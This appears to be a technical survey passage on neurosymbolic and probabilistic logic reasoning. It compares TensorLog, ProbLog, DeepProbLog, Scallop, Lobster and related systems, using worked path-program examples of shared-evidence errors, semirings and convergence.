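Joint scoring helps with recursive rules. The second path rule derives nothing by itself, but it can receive a gradient if the first is in the same graph. A drawback is that log-sum-exp distributes the gradient unevenly. With weights of 0.5 and γ = 0.01, a useful rule with the value 0.9 gets less than 1% of the gradient if another candidate has the value 1 for every picture.

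Shindo and colleagues calculate that the computation needed for a search step no longer depends on the number of candidates. They assume that each reasoning pass takes a fixed amount of computation, although a graph with more candidates is larger and takes more work. Even so, NEUMANN's measured search times on the list tasks stayed low as the search continued, while those of an earlier system that scored each rule separately rose sharply.

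### Belief propagation

Belief propagation is an older form of message passing, designed to compute probabilities. It works on a factor graph, which has one node for each uncertain variable and one for each factor, a table that scores combinations of values for the variables it connects. A variable's message to a factor combines the messages from all its other factors. It excludes the recipient's own message so that the factor doesn't count its own evidence twice. This is enough to make the results exact in a graph without loops, but if the graph has loops, evidence can still return by a longer route.

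NEUMANN does not need this exclusion because its links carry messages in only one direction, from body to rule or from rule to head. If the rules form a cycle, a value can still return to its starting point, and NEUMANN does not remove it. Taking the maximum limits the effect, since combining 0.5 with a returning 0.5 gives 0.5.

Unlike NEUMANN, belief propagation can also start from an observed conclusion and revise the probabilities of its causes. In NEUMANN, observing that no path leads from a to e would leave the edge values unchanged. Only a gradient step can use that information, by changing the rule weights or the network that produced the edge values.

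### TensorLog

*TensorLog* (Cohen, 2016) applies belief propagation to logical rules without grounding them. It builds a small factor graph for each rule, with a node for each variable and a factor for each body atom. Each node holds a vector with one weight for each constant the variable could stand for. The factor for edge(X,Z) is a matrix of the weights of all known edges. With five constants, the second path rule has 125 ground instances, but its factor graph needs only three variable nodes and two factors.

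TensorLog turns a question into a fixed sequence of matrix operations. For example, it can use the rule "two_step(X,Y) if edge(X,Z) and edge(Z,Y)" and the edge values above to find which points lie two steps from b. The input vector has a 1 for b and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying it by the edge matrix gives Z the weights 0.9 for c and 0.8 for d. Multiplying by the edge matrix again gives e the weight 0.45 + 0.48 = 0.93. If the rule's body also required town(Z), TensorLog would multiply the vector for Z, entry by entry, by the weights of the towns before the second step. These operations are differentiable, so training can adjust the weights of facts.

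When several rules have the same head, TensorLog adds their results. If a body atom has rules of its own, TensorLog calls the function for those rules instead of multiplying by a matrix. Recursive calls return zeros once they reach a fixed depth. Shindo and colleagues classify TensorLog as backward reasoning because its computation starts from a question.

The weight 0.93 is the sum, over all derivations, of the product of the weights of the facts they use. *TensorLog* (Cohen, Yang and Mazaitis, 2017) shows that belief propagation computes this sum exactly if the program has no recursion and no rule's factor graph contains a loop. Under these conditions, the computation takes time linear in the size of the program and the data. A rule whose body contains edge(X,Z), edge(Z,Y) and edge(Y,X) breaks the second condition because its three variables form a loop.

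Even an exact sum over derivations can differ from the probability that a fact is true. If edges are independent, the two-step connection from b to e has probability 0.714. The sum exceeds this by 0.216, the probability that both routes exist, because it counts worlds with both routes twice. Cohen notes that the two quantities agree when a fact has only one minimal set of supporting facts. Computing the true probability is #P-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as counting all solutions of a logical formula. Cohen and colleagues prove that this holds even for programs whose predicates have one argument and whose rules have three body atoms.

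TensorLog normally rescales the weights of all answers to sum to 1. In the example, e is the only answer, so it gets the value 1 however uncertain the edges are. Cohen and colleagues note that if the question "who is Joe's father?" returns Harry and Fred with weight 0.5 each, the result does not show whether Joe has two fathers or one whose identity is uncertain. They suggest passing each unscaled weight through a sigmoid with a learned threshold.

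These limitations allow TensorLog to be fast. In Cohen's comparison, finding paths of up to ten steps on a 16 × 16 grid took 5.2 milliseconds with TensorLog and 100 to 120 seconds with ProbLog2, which computes probabilities under the distribution semantics. In another test, Cohen trained the weights of the grid's 2,116 edges so that the highest-scoring path from each cell would end at the nearest corner. Accuracy on cells not used in training rose from 0% to 96.5%. The approximate scores were therefore good enough to learn from, at least on a task that only requires ranking the answers.

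### Later systems

Some recent systems pass messages between variables, as TensorLog does. *Neural-Symbolic Message Passing with Dynamic Pruning* (2025) does this to answer questions about knowledge graphs, which are large collections of facts about entities and their relations. It uses TensorLog's method for a single step along a relation and adds a pretrained network's predictions, so that a missing fact does not necessarily break a chain of steps.

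*GLIDR* (2025) uses messages to learn rules. Each variable holds a soft set of entities and intersects the sets it receives from the other variables in the rule. The matrix between two variables is a weighted mixture of the known predicates and a predicate that is always true, and training determines the weights. If the always-true predicate has all the weight, the two variables do not constrain each other.

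Other systems pass messages over ground rules, as NEUMANN does. *Grounding Methods for Neural-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes several existing reasoners this way, with messages going from the body atoms of a ground rule to its head. Some of these reasoners send learned vectors instead of soft truth values. However, *Learning from Less* (2025), which uses symbolic planning to guide a learning agent, still stores the positions of body atoms in an index tensor and combines alternatives with softor.

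NEUPRO, the robot safety system by Ye and colleagues, builds a new graph for each batch of images and includes only the safety rules that apply to them. A vision network supplies soft values for atoms such as "the cup is fragile" and "the cup is near the table edge". Experts write the rules, and training adjusts the network. NEUPRO handles a negated atom in a rule body by replacing its value x with 1 − x. It sends messages only once, from atoms to rule bodies and then to the final outputs, so a rule cannot use another rule's conclusion. One pass is enough for safety rules that refer directly to what the camera shows, but the path program would need repeated rounds.

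## Derivations that share evidence

A reasoner that stores only one number per fact doesn't record which input facts that number came from, so errors occur when two derivations of a conclusion rely on the same input fact. The five-edge graph is large enough to produce such an error.

### Two equivalent rules, two answers

Suppose edge(a,b) has probability 0.5, edge(b,c) and edge(b,d) each have probability 0.8, and edge(c,e) and edge(d,e) are certain. Then path(a,e) holds when edge(a,b) exists together with at least one of edge(b,c) and edge(b,d). If the edges are independent, the probability of path(a,e) is 0.5 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.48.

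A soft forward chainer can try to compute this by using multiplication for "and" and the probabilistic sum for "or", counting each ground rule once. The recursive rule used so far, "edge then path", gives path(b,e) the value 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.96 and path(a,e) the value 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.48, which is correct.

One can also define paths by adding the edge at the end ("path then edge"):

- path(X,Y) if path(X,Z) and edge(Z,Y)

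In two-valued logic, this rule derives the same facts. With soft values, it gives path(a,c) and path(a,d) the value 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 each, and path(a,e) the value 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.64, which is a third too high. The probabilistic sum is exact for independent events, but path(a,c) and path(a,d) both depend on edge(a,b), so they are often false together.

Always choosing "edge then path" does not solve the problem, because both rules give the wrong probability on some graphs. One such graph appears in *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog* (Kimmig, Demoen and colleagues, 2010). Its edges, with their probabilities in parentheses, run from a to c (0.8), a to b (0.7), b to c (0.6), c to d (0.9), c to e (0.8) and e to d (0.5). The probability of a path from a to d is 0.831, but "edge then path" gives 0.850 and "path then edge" gives 0.868.

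The cause is a failure of distributivity. In two-valued logic, "A and (B or C)" means the same as "(A and B) or (A and C)". If the three statements have the soft values a, x and y, the two forms become

a(x + y − xy) = ax + ay − axy

ax + ay − (ax)(ay) = ax + ay − a²xy

They differ by a(1 − a)xy, which is 0.16 in the five-edge example. The difference is zero when the shared fact is certain or impossible, and for given x and y it is largest when a is 0.5.

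Multiplication does distribute over the maximum, so with the maximum as "or" both rules give path(a,e) the value 0.40, which is the probability of one route and ignores the other. Multiplication also distributes over addition, so with addition as "or" both rules give 0.80, the sum over derivations that TensorLog computes. Distributivity therefore makes the answer independent of how the rules are written, but the answer can still be wrong.

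### The disjoint-sum problem

The probability of a single derivation is the product of the probabilities of the input facts it uses, with each fact counted once. The two derivations of path(a,e) each have probability 0.4, but their sum is too high by 0.32, the probability of the worlds that contain both routes, because it counts those worlds twice.

Counting the route through d only in worlds where edge(b,c) is missing removes the overlap. The route then contributes only 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08, and 0.4 + 0.08 gives the correct 0.48. Computing the probability that at least one derivation holds, without counting any world twice, is called the disjoint-sum problem. Kimmig and colleagues note that it is #P-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

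The difficulty grows with the number of derivations, because each one may overlap with all the others. The inclusion-exclusion formula adds the probabilities of single derivations, subtracts those of pairs, adds those of triples and so on, which takes 1,023 terms for ten derivations. Kimmig and colleagues report that a system using this formula could handle about ten derivations. A network with only a few dozen edges can have a million paths between two points.

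Some systems avoid the problem by restricting the programs they accept. PRISM, an early probabilistic logic language, requires that no two derivations of a conclusion hold in the same world. The path program breaks this requirement whenever a graph has two routes between the same nodes.

### When the shared item is a rule

Derivations can also reuse a rule. Suppose the only edges are edge(a,b), edge(b,c) and edge(c,e), all certain, and the "edge then path" rule has weight 0.5. Deriving path(a,e) uses this rule twice, first to derive path(b,e) and then to derive path(a,e) from it. A system that multiplies by the weight each time first derives path(a,e) with the value 0.25.

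If the weight is the probability that the program contains the rule, as in Scallop, the correct value is 0.5. The error grows with the length of the chain. A path of ten edges needs nine applications of the rule, and multiplying in the weight each time gives 0.5 to the power 9, or about 0.002.

In ProbLog, a probabilistic extension of the logic language Prolog, 0.25 is correct. As Derkinderen and colleagues explain, each ground instance of a weighted rule has its own auxiliary fact, so the two applications succeed or fail independently.

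### Carrying formulas instead of numbers

The errors disappear if a reasoner attaches a formula to each fact and postpones the arithmetic. The formula represents the combinations of input facts that are enough to derive that fact. In 2015, Jonas Vlasselaer and colleagues introduced Tc_P, an operator that builds these formulas during forward chaining.

Tsamoura, Gutiérrez-Basulto and Kimmig (2019), in *Beyond the Grounding Bottleneck*, define the operator as follows. Every input fact has itself as its formula. For any other atom A, Tc_P takes all ground rules with head A whose body atoms already have formulas. It joins the formulas within each body by "and" (∧), and joins the results for the different rules by "or" (∨):

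new λ(A) = OR, over all ground rules "A if B₁, …, Bₙ", of λ(B₁) ∧ … ∧ λ(Bₙ)

Here λ(A) is the formula attached to A. With ab short for edge(a,b) and so on, the formulas leading to path(a,e) develop like this:

| Round | Fact | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | path(c,e) | ce |
| 1 | path(d,e) | de |
| 2 | path(b,e) | (bc ∧ ce) ∨ (bd ∧ de) |
| 3 | path(a,e) | ab ∧ ((bc ∧ ce) ∨ (bd ∧ de)) |

The "path then edge" rule gives path(a,e) the formula (ab ∧ bc ∧ ce) ∨ (ab ∧ bd ∧ de). The two formulas look different but are true in the same worlds, so both have probability 0.48. Formulas also handle the shared rule correctly. If r is the auxiliary fact for the rule, using the rule twice gives r ∧ r, which is equivalent to r and so has probability 0.5.

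Tsamoura and colleagues cite a theorem by Vlasselaer and colleagues that justifies the method. After any number of rounds, an atom holds in every world that makes its formula true, so stopping early gives a lower bound on the atom's probability. After enough rounds, the formula is true in exactly the worlds where the atom holds. The iteration ends when every new formula is logically equivalent to the old one. Cycles do not prevent this, because a detour round a cycle does not change a formula's meaning.

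Bogaerts and Van den Broeck (2015), in *Knowledge Compilation of Logic Programs Using Approximation Fixpoint Theory*, describe this as running forward chaining for all possible inputs at once. Five points allow more than 33 million graphs, and a single formula for path(a,e) covers them all. The formulas can also be used to check automatically whether two programs define the same relation. Bogaerts and Van den Broeck propose, for example, comparing the "edge then path" rule with a rule that joins two paths.

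Bogaerts and Van den Broeck show that the formulas can be built in polynomial time if they are stored as Boolean circuits, which let formulas share parts. But such a circuit gives no quick way to compute a probability.

### From a formula to a probability

A model of a formula is an assignment of true or false to the input facts that makes the formula true. Weighted model counting sums the probabilities of all models, which gives the success probability from the distribution semantics. The formula for path(a,e), omitting the two certain edges, is ab ∧ (bc ∨ bd). It has three models, with probabilities 0.32, 0.08 and 0.08, which sum to 0.48.

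Listing the models is impractical when there are many facts. Instead, most systems first compile the formula into an equivalent circuit with two special properties, as Derkinderen and colleagues describe. Parts joined by "and" must have no facts in common, which makes them independent. Parts joined by "or" must never be true together. The formula for path(a,e) then becomes

ab ∧ (bc ∨ (¬bc ∧ bd))

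where ¬ means "not". Replacing "and" by multiplication and "or" by addition now gives the exact probability:

0.5 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.48

Binary decision diagrams are a widely used kind of circuit that branches on one fact at a time. According to *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (2013), the original ProbLog was the first probabilistic programming system to use them for this purpose. Kimmig and colleagues report that these diagrams can handle tens of thousands of derivations.

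Compilation does not remove the worst-case difficulty, because weighted model counting is also #P-complete. *DNF Sampling for ProbLog Inference* (2010) identifies two points where exact computation can fail. The number of derivations can be exponential in the number of uncertain facts, and even if a system collects them all, the decision diagram can be too large for memory.

A system can compile a formula into a circuit once and reuse the circuit whenever the probabilities change. Each evaluation takes time proportional to the circuit's size. This suits neural networks, whose outputs change during training while the rules stay the same.

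Finding the relevant ground rules can be the slowest step when a small answer lies within a large database. Tsamoura and colleagues address this with vProbLog, which runs Tc_P on a Datalog engine and does not ground the program in advance. It updates a formula only if the formula of some body atom has changed. On LUBM, a benchmark for querying knowledge bases, vProbLog answered each of 14 standard queries over 19,000 uncertain facts within a few minutes. ProbLog's own implementation of Tc_P could not feasibly answer most of these queries. For ten of them, vProbLog computed exact answers over a million facts in seconds. But these queries have simple formulas. On three older benchmarks with complex formulas, vProbLog was faster than the existing implementation but could only approximate the answers.

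### Gradients in DeepProbLog

A compiled circuit contains only additions and multiplications once the probabilities are in place, so it is differentiable. DeepProbLog uses such circuits to train neural networks. As Derkinderen and colleagues describe, it replaces each probability p by a pair (p, ∇p), where ∇p is the list of derivatives of p with respect to the learnable probabilities. The pairs combine as follows:

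(p, ∇p) + (q, ∇q) = (p + q, ∇p + ∇q)

(p, ∇p) × (q, ∇q) = (pq, q∇p + p∇q)

These are the ordinary sum and product rules of calculus, so one pass through the circuit gives both the probability and its gradient. In the weather program, suppose the network gives clouds a probability of 0.6 and humidity has a learnable probability of 0.8. The probability of wet is then 0.74. If wet is labelled true, the loss is −log 0.74. Its derivative is −0.54 with respect to clouds and −0.41 with respect to humidity, so gradient descent raises both probabilities.

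The derivative of an exact probability has a simple meaning. It is the difference between the conclusion's probability when the input fact is true and its probability when the fact is false. For edge(b,c), these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, because the route through d can replace the route through c. The derivative is therefore only 0.1. Soft operators can distort it:

| Method | Value of path(a,e) | Derivative for edge(a,b) | Derivatives for edge(b,c) and edge(b,d) |
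|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.1 and 0.1 |
| Product and probabilistic sum, "path then edge" | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.3 and 0.3 |
| Product and maximum | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.5 and 0 |

With the probabilistic sum, the two replaceable edges get three times the gradient they should. With the maximum, one of them gets five times too much and the other gets nothing. (The routes are tied here, so the choice between them is arbitrary.)

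### Provenance semirings

Numbers and formulas can both be tags, which a reasoner attaches to facts and combines as it applies rules. Todd Green, Grigoris Karvounarakis and Val Tannen developed a general theory of tags for databases in 2007. In their theory, a provenance semiring consists of a set of tags, an operation ⊗ for "and", an operation ⊕ for "or", and two special tags, 0 for false and 1 for true. The order and grouping of the inputs must not matter for either operation, and ⊗ must distribute over ⊕.

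The same forward chainer can then perform different kinds of reasoning, depending on the tags. With true and false as tags, it computes the ordinary T_P, and with formulas, it computes Tc_P. Multiplication and the probabilistic sum do not form a semiring because multiplication does not distribute over the probabilistic sum, which is why "edge then path" and "path then edge" gave different results.

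A semiring's result also depends on where a system applies it. Ordinary addition and multiplication give the exact 0.48 in a compiled circuit, whose alternatives never overlap, but 0.80 if the reasoner applies them directly during forward chaining. Derkinderen and colleagues apply the maximum and multiplication to the weather program's possible worlds and get 0.3 for wet, the probability of the most likely world that contains it. Applying them to derivations instead would give 0.5, the probability of the sprinkler alone.

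### Scallop's tags

Li and colleagues built Scallop around this theory. It offers eight differentiable types of tag, of which they describe three in detail.

Max-min tags take the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". A conclusion has the value of the weakest fact in its strongest derivation, and only that fact receives a gradient. Each operation takes constant time.

Add-multiply tags use multiplication for "and" and addition for "or", with sums capped at 1. Addition is correct when the alternatives exclude each other, as in the digit-sum task. But the cap breaks distributivity. In the five-edge example, "edge then path" first reduces path(b,e) from 1.6 to 1 and then gives path(a,e) the value 0.5, while "path then edge" gives path(a,e) the value 0.8. Scallop ignores the cap when it computes gradients, so the edges still receive them.

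Top-k tags are a compromise between numbers and complete formulas. Each tag contains up to k derivations, stored as sets of input facts. For "or", Scallop pools the derivations of both alternatives and keeps the k most probable. For "and", it merges each derivation of one atom with each derivation of the other, discards contradictory combinations, and again keeps the k most probable. Finally, it applies weighted model counting to the remaining derivations.

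| Tags | path(a,e) by "edge then path" | path(a,e) by "path then edge" | Uncertain edges that receive a gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 0.5 | 0.5 | edge(a,b) |
| Add-multiply | 0.5 | 0.8 | all three |
| Top-k, k = 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | edge(a,b) and one of the other two |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.48 | 0.48 | all three |
| Exact probability | 0.48 | 0.48 | all three |

With k = 1, the result here is the same as with multiplication and the maximum, but the two methods differ when a derivation uses a fact more than once. A set contains each fact only once, so in the chain with the weighted rule, k = 1 gives the correct 0.5 instead of 0.25.

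For programs without negation, top-k tags never overestimate a probability, because leaving out derivations can only lower it. The underestimate can be large when there are many weak derivations. If a fact has twenty independent derivations, each with probability 0.1, its probability is 0.88, but k = 1 gives 0.1 and k = 3 gives 0.27.

Scallop can also discard a derivation too early. Suppose p follows from either x, which has probability 0.6, or y, which has probability 0.5. If q follows only from y and the goal requires both p and q, then y alone is enough to prove the goal, which has probability 0.5. With k = 1, Scallop keeps only x for p, so the goal appears to need both x and y and gets probability 0.3. With k = 2, it gets the correct value. The top-k operations therefore do not strictly satisfy distributivity either. Li and colleagues allow tags that violate some of the laws because they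 can still be useful in practice.

ProbLog's bounded approximation, which Kimmig and colleagues describe, also provides an upper bound. It searches for derivations and stops following one when its probability falls below a threshold. The completed derivations give a lower bound, and adding the unfinished ones as if they had succeeded gives an upper bound. If the search has completed the route through c but has followed the other only as far as edge(a,b), the probability of path(a,e) must lie between 0.40 and 0.50. The algorithm lowers the threshold until the gap between the bounds is small enough. Scallop's top-k tags don't show how much probability is missing.

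### Scallop's accuracy and running times

Li and colleagues compared Scallop with DeepProbLog on handwritten-digit tasks where the only label is the result of a calculation or comparison. The table gives the average training time in seconds for one pass through the data.

| Task | Max-min | Add-multiply | Top-3 | Top-10 | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 34 | 88 | 72 | 185 | 21,430 |
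| Sum of three digits | 34 | 119 | 71 | 1,430 | 30,898 |
| Sum of four digits | 34 | 154 | 77 | 4,329 | timed out |
| Comparing two digits | 35 | 42 | 34 | 43 | 2,540 |

Top-3 tags were about 300 times as fast as DeepProbLog on the sum of two digits, and Li and colleagues report no loss of accuracy. On the sum of four digits, DeepProbLog took 40 days for 4,000 training examples. But the speedup depends on the set-up, since DeepProbLog took only 471 seconds for the sum of two digits in Takemura and Inoue's comparison.

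Training time grows quickly with k. On the task of summing four digits, training was 56 times slower with k = 10 than with k = 3. Li and colleagues describe k = 1 as Scallop's default and recommend k = 3 as a good balance between speed and detail.

One of the harder tasks for Scallop was to read and evaluate handwritten formulas with up to seven symbols, with only the final result as the label. Scallop reached 97.9% with k = 5, slightly below the 98.5% of a method designed for this task. With a quarter of the training data, Scallop scored 93.0% and the other method 93.3%.

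In a maze game, a Scallop program chose moves from images of the board. It reached the goal in 99.4% of games after 50 training games, while a purely neural agent reached it in 84.9% after 50,000. The comparison is uneven because the Scallop program contained the rules, which the neural agent had to learn. The program gave every cell a probability of 0.99 so that longer routes scored lower. It used the resulting scores to rank moves, so it matters little whether they are correct probabilities.

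The most exact tags did not always give the most accurate results. In the overall comparison, top-k tags did best on six of the nine tasks, add-multiply tags on two, including comparing two digits, and max-min tags on one. Li and colleagues therefore treat the type of tag as a setting to tune for each application.

### Faster hardware

Scallop runs its logical reasoning on the CPU, while the neural network runs on a GPU. *Lobster* (Biberstein, Devietti and colleagues, 2025) moves the reasoning to the GPU too. It stores each relation as a table with an extra column for the tags, and processes many rows at once. Another column identifies the training example each fact belongs to, which prevents Lobster from combining facts from different examples.

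Across eight applications, Lobster was on average 5.3 times as fast as Scallop, and in some cases more than 100 times as fast. Complete training runs were 1.2 to 16 times as fast, because they also include time spent on the neural network, which was already running on a graphics processor. Moving to the graphics processor can slow down very small problems. In predicting how RNA folds, Lobster was 40% slower than Scallop on the shortest sequence, but often about a hundred times faster on longer ones.

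One of the tests, Pathfinder, uses the path program itself. A network estimates from an image of dashed lines which neighbouring cells of a grid are connected. The program then determines whether a path joins two dots, and the label is only yes or no. Lobster reduced the training time from 41 hours to 32. Biberstein and colleagues report 87.4% accuracy for the neurosymbolic method and 71.4% for purely neural methods. Much of this gap comes from the choice of baseline, since Li and colleagues report a gain of only 4% over the image network that Scallop itself used.

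Lobster gives up some exactness for speed. A graphics processor works best when all tags have the same fixed size, so Lobster supports top-k tags only for k = 1, with at most 300 facts per derivation. It would therefore give path(a,e) the value 0.40. Biberstein and colleagues consider one derivation enough for most practical applications and write that Lobster could easily support more. A larger k would need more memory for each tag, and each "and" would have to compare up to k² combinations.

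Biberstein and colleagues also tested exact reasoning by running ProbLog on two applications that need probabilities but no gradients, the RNA task and a program that searches software for errors. All but one of the runs exceeded the two-hour limit.

*REASON* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines why graphics processors handle such reasoning poorly. In six neurosymbolic systems, the logical and probabilistic parts took between 35% and 64% of the running time. Logical operations used only 15% of the processor's computing capacity, compared with 97% for matrix multiplication. The logical operations access scattered memory locations, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for data.

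REASON is a design for a chip that works alongside the graphics processor. It represents logical formulas and probabilistic models as circuits, removes parts that contribute little, and splits large operations into steps with two inputs. Tree-shaped hardware units carry out these steps in parallel. Wan and colleagues report that it runs 12 to 50 times as fast as desktop and edge graphics processors and is 310 to 681 times as energy-efficient. It completes a task in 0.8 seconds while using 2.12 watts.

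The six systems include neither Scallop nor DeepProbLog, but REASON accelerates sums and products, the same operations that a compiled ProbLog circuit contains. The chip would speed up the evaluation of such a circuit but not its compilation, since REASON prepares its circuits in advance. Faster hardware also cannot overcome exponential growth. If each additional uncertain fact doubles the size of a circuit, a 50-fold speed-up allows only five or six more facts in the same time.

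## Repeated steps, long chains and negation

In two-valued forward chaining, deriving a fact a second time changes nothing, and the process stops at a fixed point. Soft values can keep changing long after every derivation has run. Whether they converge, and to what values, depends on the operators, cycles in the rules and negation.

### Growth by repetition

Each round applies all the rules again, including those that have already fired. Suppose a rule proposes the value 0.5 for a fact in every round, and the system merges each proposal with the fact's previous value by the probabilistic sum, as ∂ILP does. Merging turns a value v into v + 0.5 − 0.5v, which halves its distance from 1. After t steps, the value is

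1 − 0.5^t

If each step proposes 0.5 for the same fact, the fact's value is 0.5 after one step, 0.75 after two and 0.97 after five, although the evidence has not changed. If each step proposes b instead, the value after t steps is 1 − (1 − b)^t, which tends to 1 as t grows for every b above 0.

The values of derived facts therefore depend on the number of steps. Training a system with five steps and then running it with twenty allows longer derivations, but it also raises the values of facts that needed only one step. The same happens to false atoms derived by wrong rules. If a wrong pair of rules in ∂ILP has 10% of the weight and derives a false atom from facts that are certain, the atom's value is 0.1 after one step and 0.65 after ten.

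Repetition also changes the gradient. The derivative of the merged value with respect to b is t(1 − b)^(t − 1), so weak proposals get the stronger training signal described earlier. For b = 0.5, however, the derivative falls from 1 after one step to 0.31 after five and 0.02 after ten, because the merged value is already close to 1.

Log-sum-exp, which Shindo and colleagues use in NEUMANN, grows far more slowly. Each merge adds one more copy of the proposal to the sum of exponentials, so the value after t steps is about 0.5 + γ ln t, whereas the maximum would stay at 0.5. With γ = 0.01, the value is 0.516 after five steps and 0.546 after a hundred. NEUMANN merges twice per round, once at the rule node and once at the atom node, which roughly doubles the excess over 0.5, to 0.027 after five rounds.

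### Values fed round a cycle

A system could avoid this growth by recomputing each derived fact from the rules in every round, without merging in its previous value. This works if no fact depends on itself, but a cycle brings the growth back.

Suppose a road leads from b to c with probability 0.5, and a two-way road joins a and b with probability 1. Driving from b to a and back does not help in reaching c, so path(b,c) has probability 0.5. But the "edge then path" rule derives path(a,c) from path(b,c), and then path(b,c) from path(a,c). If the system combines the direct road and the detour by the probabilistic sum, it feeds the value of path(b,c) back into path(b,c) every two rounds as if it were independent evidence. The value rises from 0.5 to 0.75, then to 0.875, and converges to 1, the only solution of x = 0.5 + 0.5x.

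In the limit, path(b,c) is 1 for any positive value of edge(b,c). The gradient with respect to edge(b,c) is therefore 0, although the exact derivative is 1. The effect is weaker when the two-way road is also uncertain. If each direction has the value 0.9, path(b,c) converges to 0.84, and if each has the value 0.5, it converges to 0.57. The correct value is 0.5 in all three cases, and multiplication with the maximum gives this result because a detour can never have a higher value than the direct route.

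Addition gives worse results. If a two-way road is certain, the value of path(b,c) grows without limit, and if the road has a value of 0.9 in each direction, the value of path(b,c) approaches 2.63. Li and colleagues capped the sums of Scallop's add-multiply tags at 1. They also made the test for whether such a tag has settled always return "true", so that the program cannot run forever. They note that this second change makes the tags less suitable for complex recursive programs.

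### Decay along chains

While repetition raises values, multiplication lowers them along a chain. The table shows the conjunction of ten facts with equal values.

| Value of each fact | Product | Derivative of the product for each fact | Minimum | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0 |

The decay can be correct. If ten independent roads each exist with probability 0.9, the probability that all ten exist is 0.35. The decay causes trouble when a system counts a fact as true only above 0.5, since the probability that even seven such roads all exist is only 0.48. It also weakens the gradients early in training, when many values are near 0.5, unless the loss compensates, as cross-entropy does for positive examples.

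When a system multiplies values along chains and also merges by the probabilistic sum, the growth from repeated merging eventually outweighs the shrinkage from multiplication. Suppose a chain has three edges, each with the value 0.5. The paths of one, two and three edges to the end of the chain have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. With the rule "edge then path" and merging in every round, their computed values after five rounds are 0.97, 0.86 and 0.59, and all three tend to 1.

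LatentGamma, Mejri's smooth version of T_P, replaces the product of a rule's k body atoms with a sigmoid of their sum. It subtracts k − ½ from the sum and multiplies the result by a sharpness of 10 before applying the sigmoid. Mejri argues that this avoids the shrinking gradients of long products, but the gradients stay large only when the sum is close to k − ½. Ten body atoms at 0.96 give 0.73, with a derivative of about 2 for each atom, whereas multiplication gives 0.66 with a derivative of 0.69. Ten atoms at 0.9 give only 0.007, with a derivative of 0.07, and at 0.5 the derivative is below 10⁻¹⁸. LatentGamma therefore suits facts that are nearly certain, and a chain of moderately uncertain ones would need a gentler sigmoid.

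### Convergence to the wrong values

Kettmann and colleagues rely on Alfred Tarski's 1955 theorem that every monotone operator on a complete lattice has a least fixed point. A complete lattice is an ordered set in which every subset has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Valuations with entries from 0 to 1 form such a lattice, and the usual soft "and" and "or" operators are monotone. If the update also never lowers a value, the values must converge, because they cannot exceed 1. AbdAlmageed notes this about SoftReason, which stops after a fixed number of steps.

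An update can converge to a wrong limit. Mejri proves that LatentGamma converges from every starting point, but notes that the limit is in general 1 for every atom, including those that no rule can derive. A sigmoid is never exactly 0, so each false atom gains a small amount c per step. The update has the form of a probabilistic sum, so these gains accumulate to 1 − (1 − c)^t after t steps and pass 0.5 after about 0.69/c steps.

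Mejri's main theorem therefore applies within a window of step counts, after the derivations have had time to finish and before the gains have accumulated. Within that window, if a formula sets the weights, the atoms above 0.5 are exactly those in the least fixed point. If no atom is the head of more than ten rules, the window lasts for at least 360,000 steps. With up to a hundred rules per atom, the theorem guarantees only 99 steps, too few for a derivation 200 steps deep. Sharper sigmoids extend the window. A function that is exactly 0 below its threshold would remove the limit, but Mejri keeps the sigmoid because that function's derivatives vanish at the threshold.

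LatentGamma derived the right facts within 32 steps in all 2,000 tests, on programs with up to 504 atoms. These tests used the weights from the formula, and Mejri gives no guarantee that gradient descent would find them.

### The absorption law

A stronger condition makes the values settle after finitely many steps and makes cycles harmless. In the notation of provenance semirings, where ⊕ stands for "or" and ⊗ for "and", it is the absorption law:

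t₁ ⊕ (t₁ ⊗ t₂) = t₁

A derivation with a detour uses everything that the direct derivation uses, plus something more. If the direct derivation has the value t₁, the detour has a value of the form t₁ ⊗ t₂, and the absorption law ensures that combining the two gives t₁. For t₁ = 0.5 and t₂ = 0.9, multiplication gives the detour the value 0.45. The maximum of the two values is 0.5, as the law requires, but addition gives 0.95 and the probabilistic sum gives 0.725. Li and colleagues list absorption among the properties that Scallop's tags should have.

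Abo Khamis, Ngo and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of Datalog over (Pre-) Semirings*, study the more general case in which a few trips round a cycle may still change a value. If one trip multiplies a value by u, the contributions of zero to p trips add up to

1 ⊕ u ⊕ u² ⊕ … ⊕ u^p

A semiring is p-stable if adding u^(p+1) to the sum 1 ⊕ u ⊕ … ⊕ u^p doesn't change it for any u. For p = 0, the condition is 1 ⊕ u = 1, and multiplying both sides by t₁ gives the absorption law, so *Circuits and Formulas for Datalog over Semirings* (2025) treats "absorptive" and "0-stable" as the same property.

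Abo Khamis and colleagues prove that every Datalog program reaches its fixed point in finitely many steps if and only if each element u of the semiring is stable for some p. Ordinary addition fails this condition because the sum 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … never stops growing. The approach to 2.63 in the road example does not count as reaching a fixed point because it takes infinitely many steps. The probabilistic sum satisfies 1 ⊕ u = 1, but multiplication does not distribute over it, so the theorem does not apply and the absorption law fails.

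If p = 0, the number of steps is at most the number of ground atoms that the rules could derive, as in two-valued forward chaining. A derivation deeper than this must use some atom twice along one branch. Cutting out the part between the two uses leaves a shallower derivation, which absorbs the deeper one.

The shortest-path semiring, for example, is 0-stable. It adds lengths along a route and takes the minimum over routes. Multiplying values along a route and taking the maximum over routes is equivalent, because replacing each value v with the length −log v turns products into sums and the largest value into the shortest length. A semiring that keeps the p + 1 shortest lengths instead of one is p-stable.

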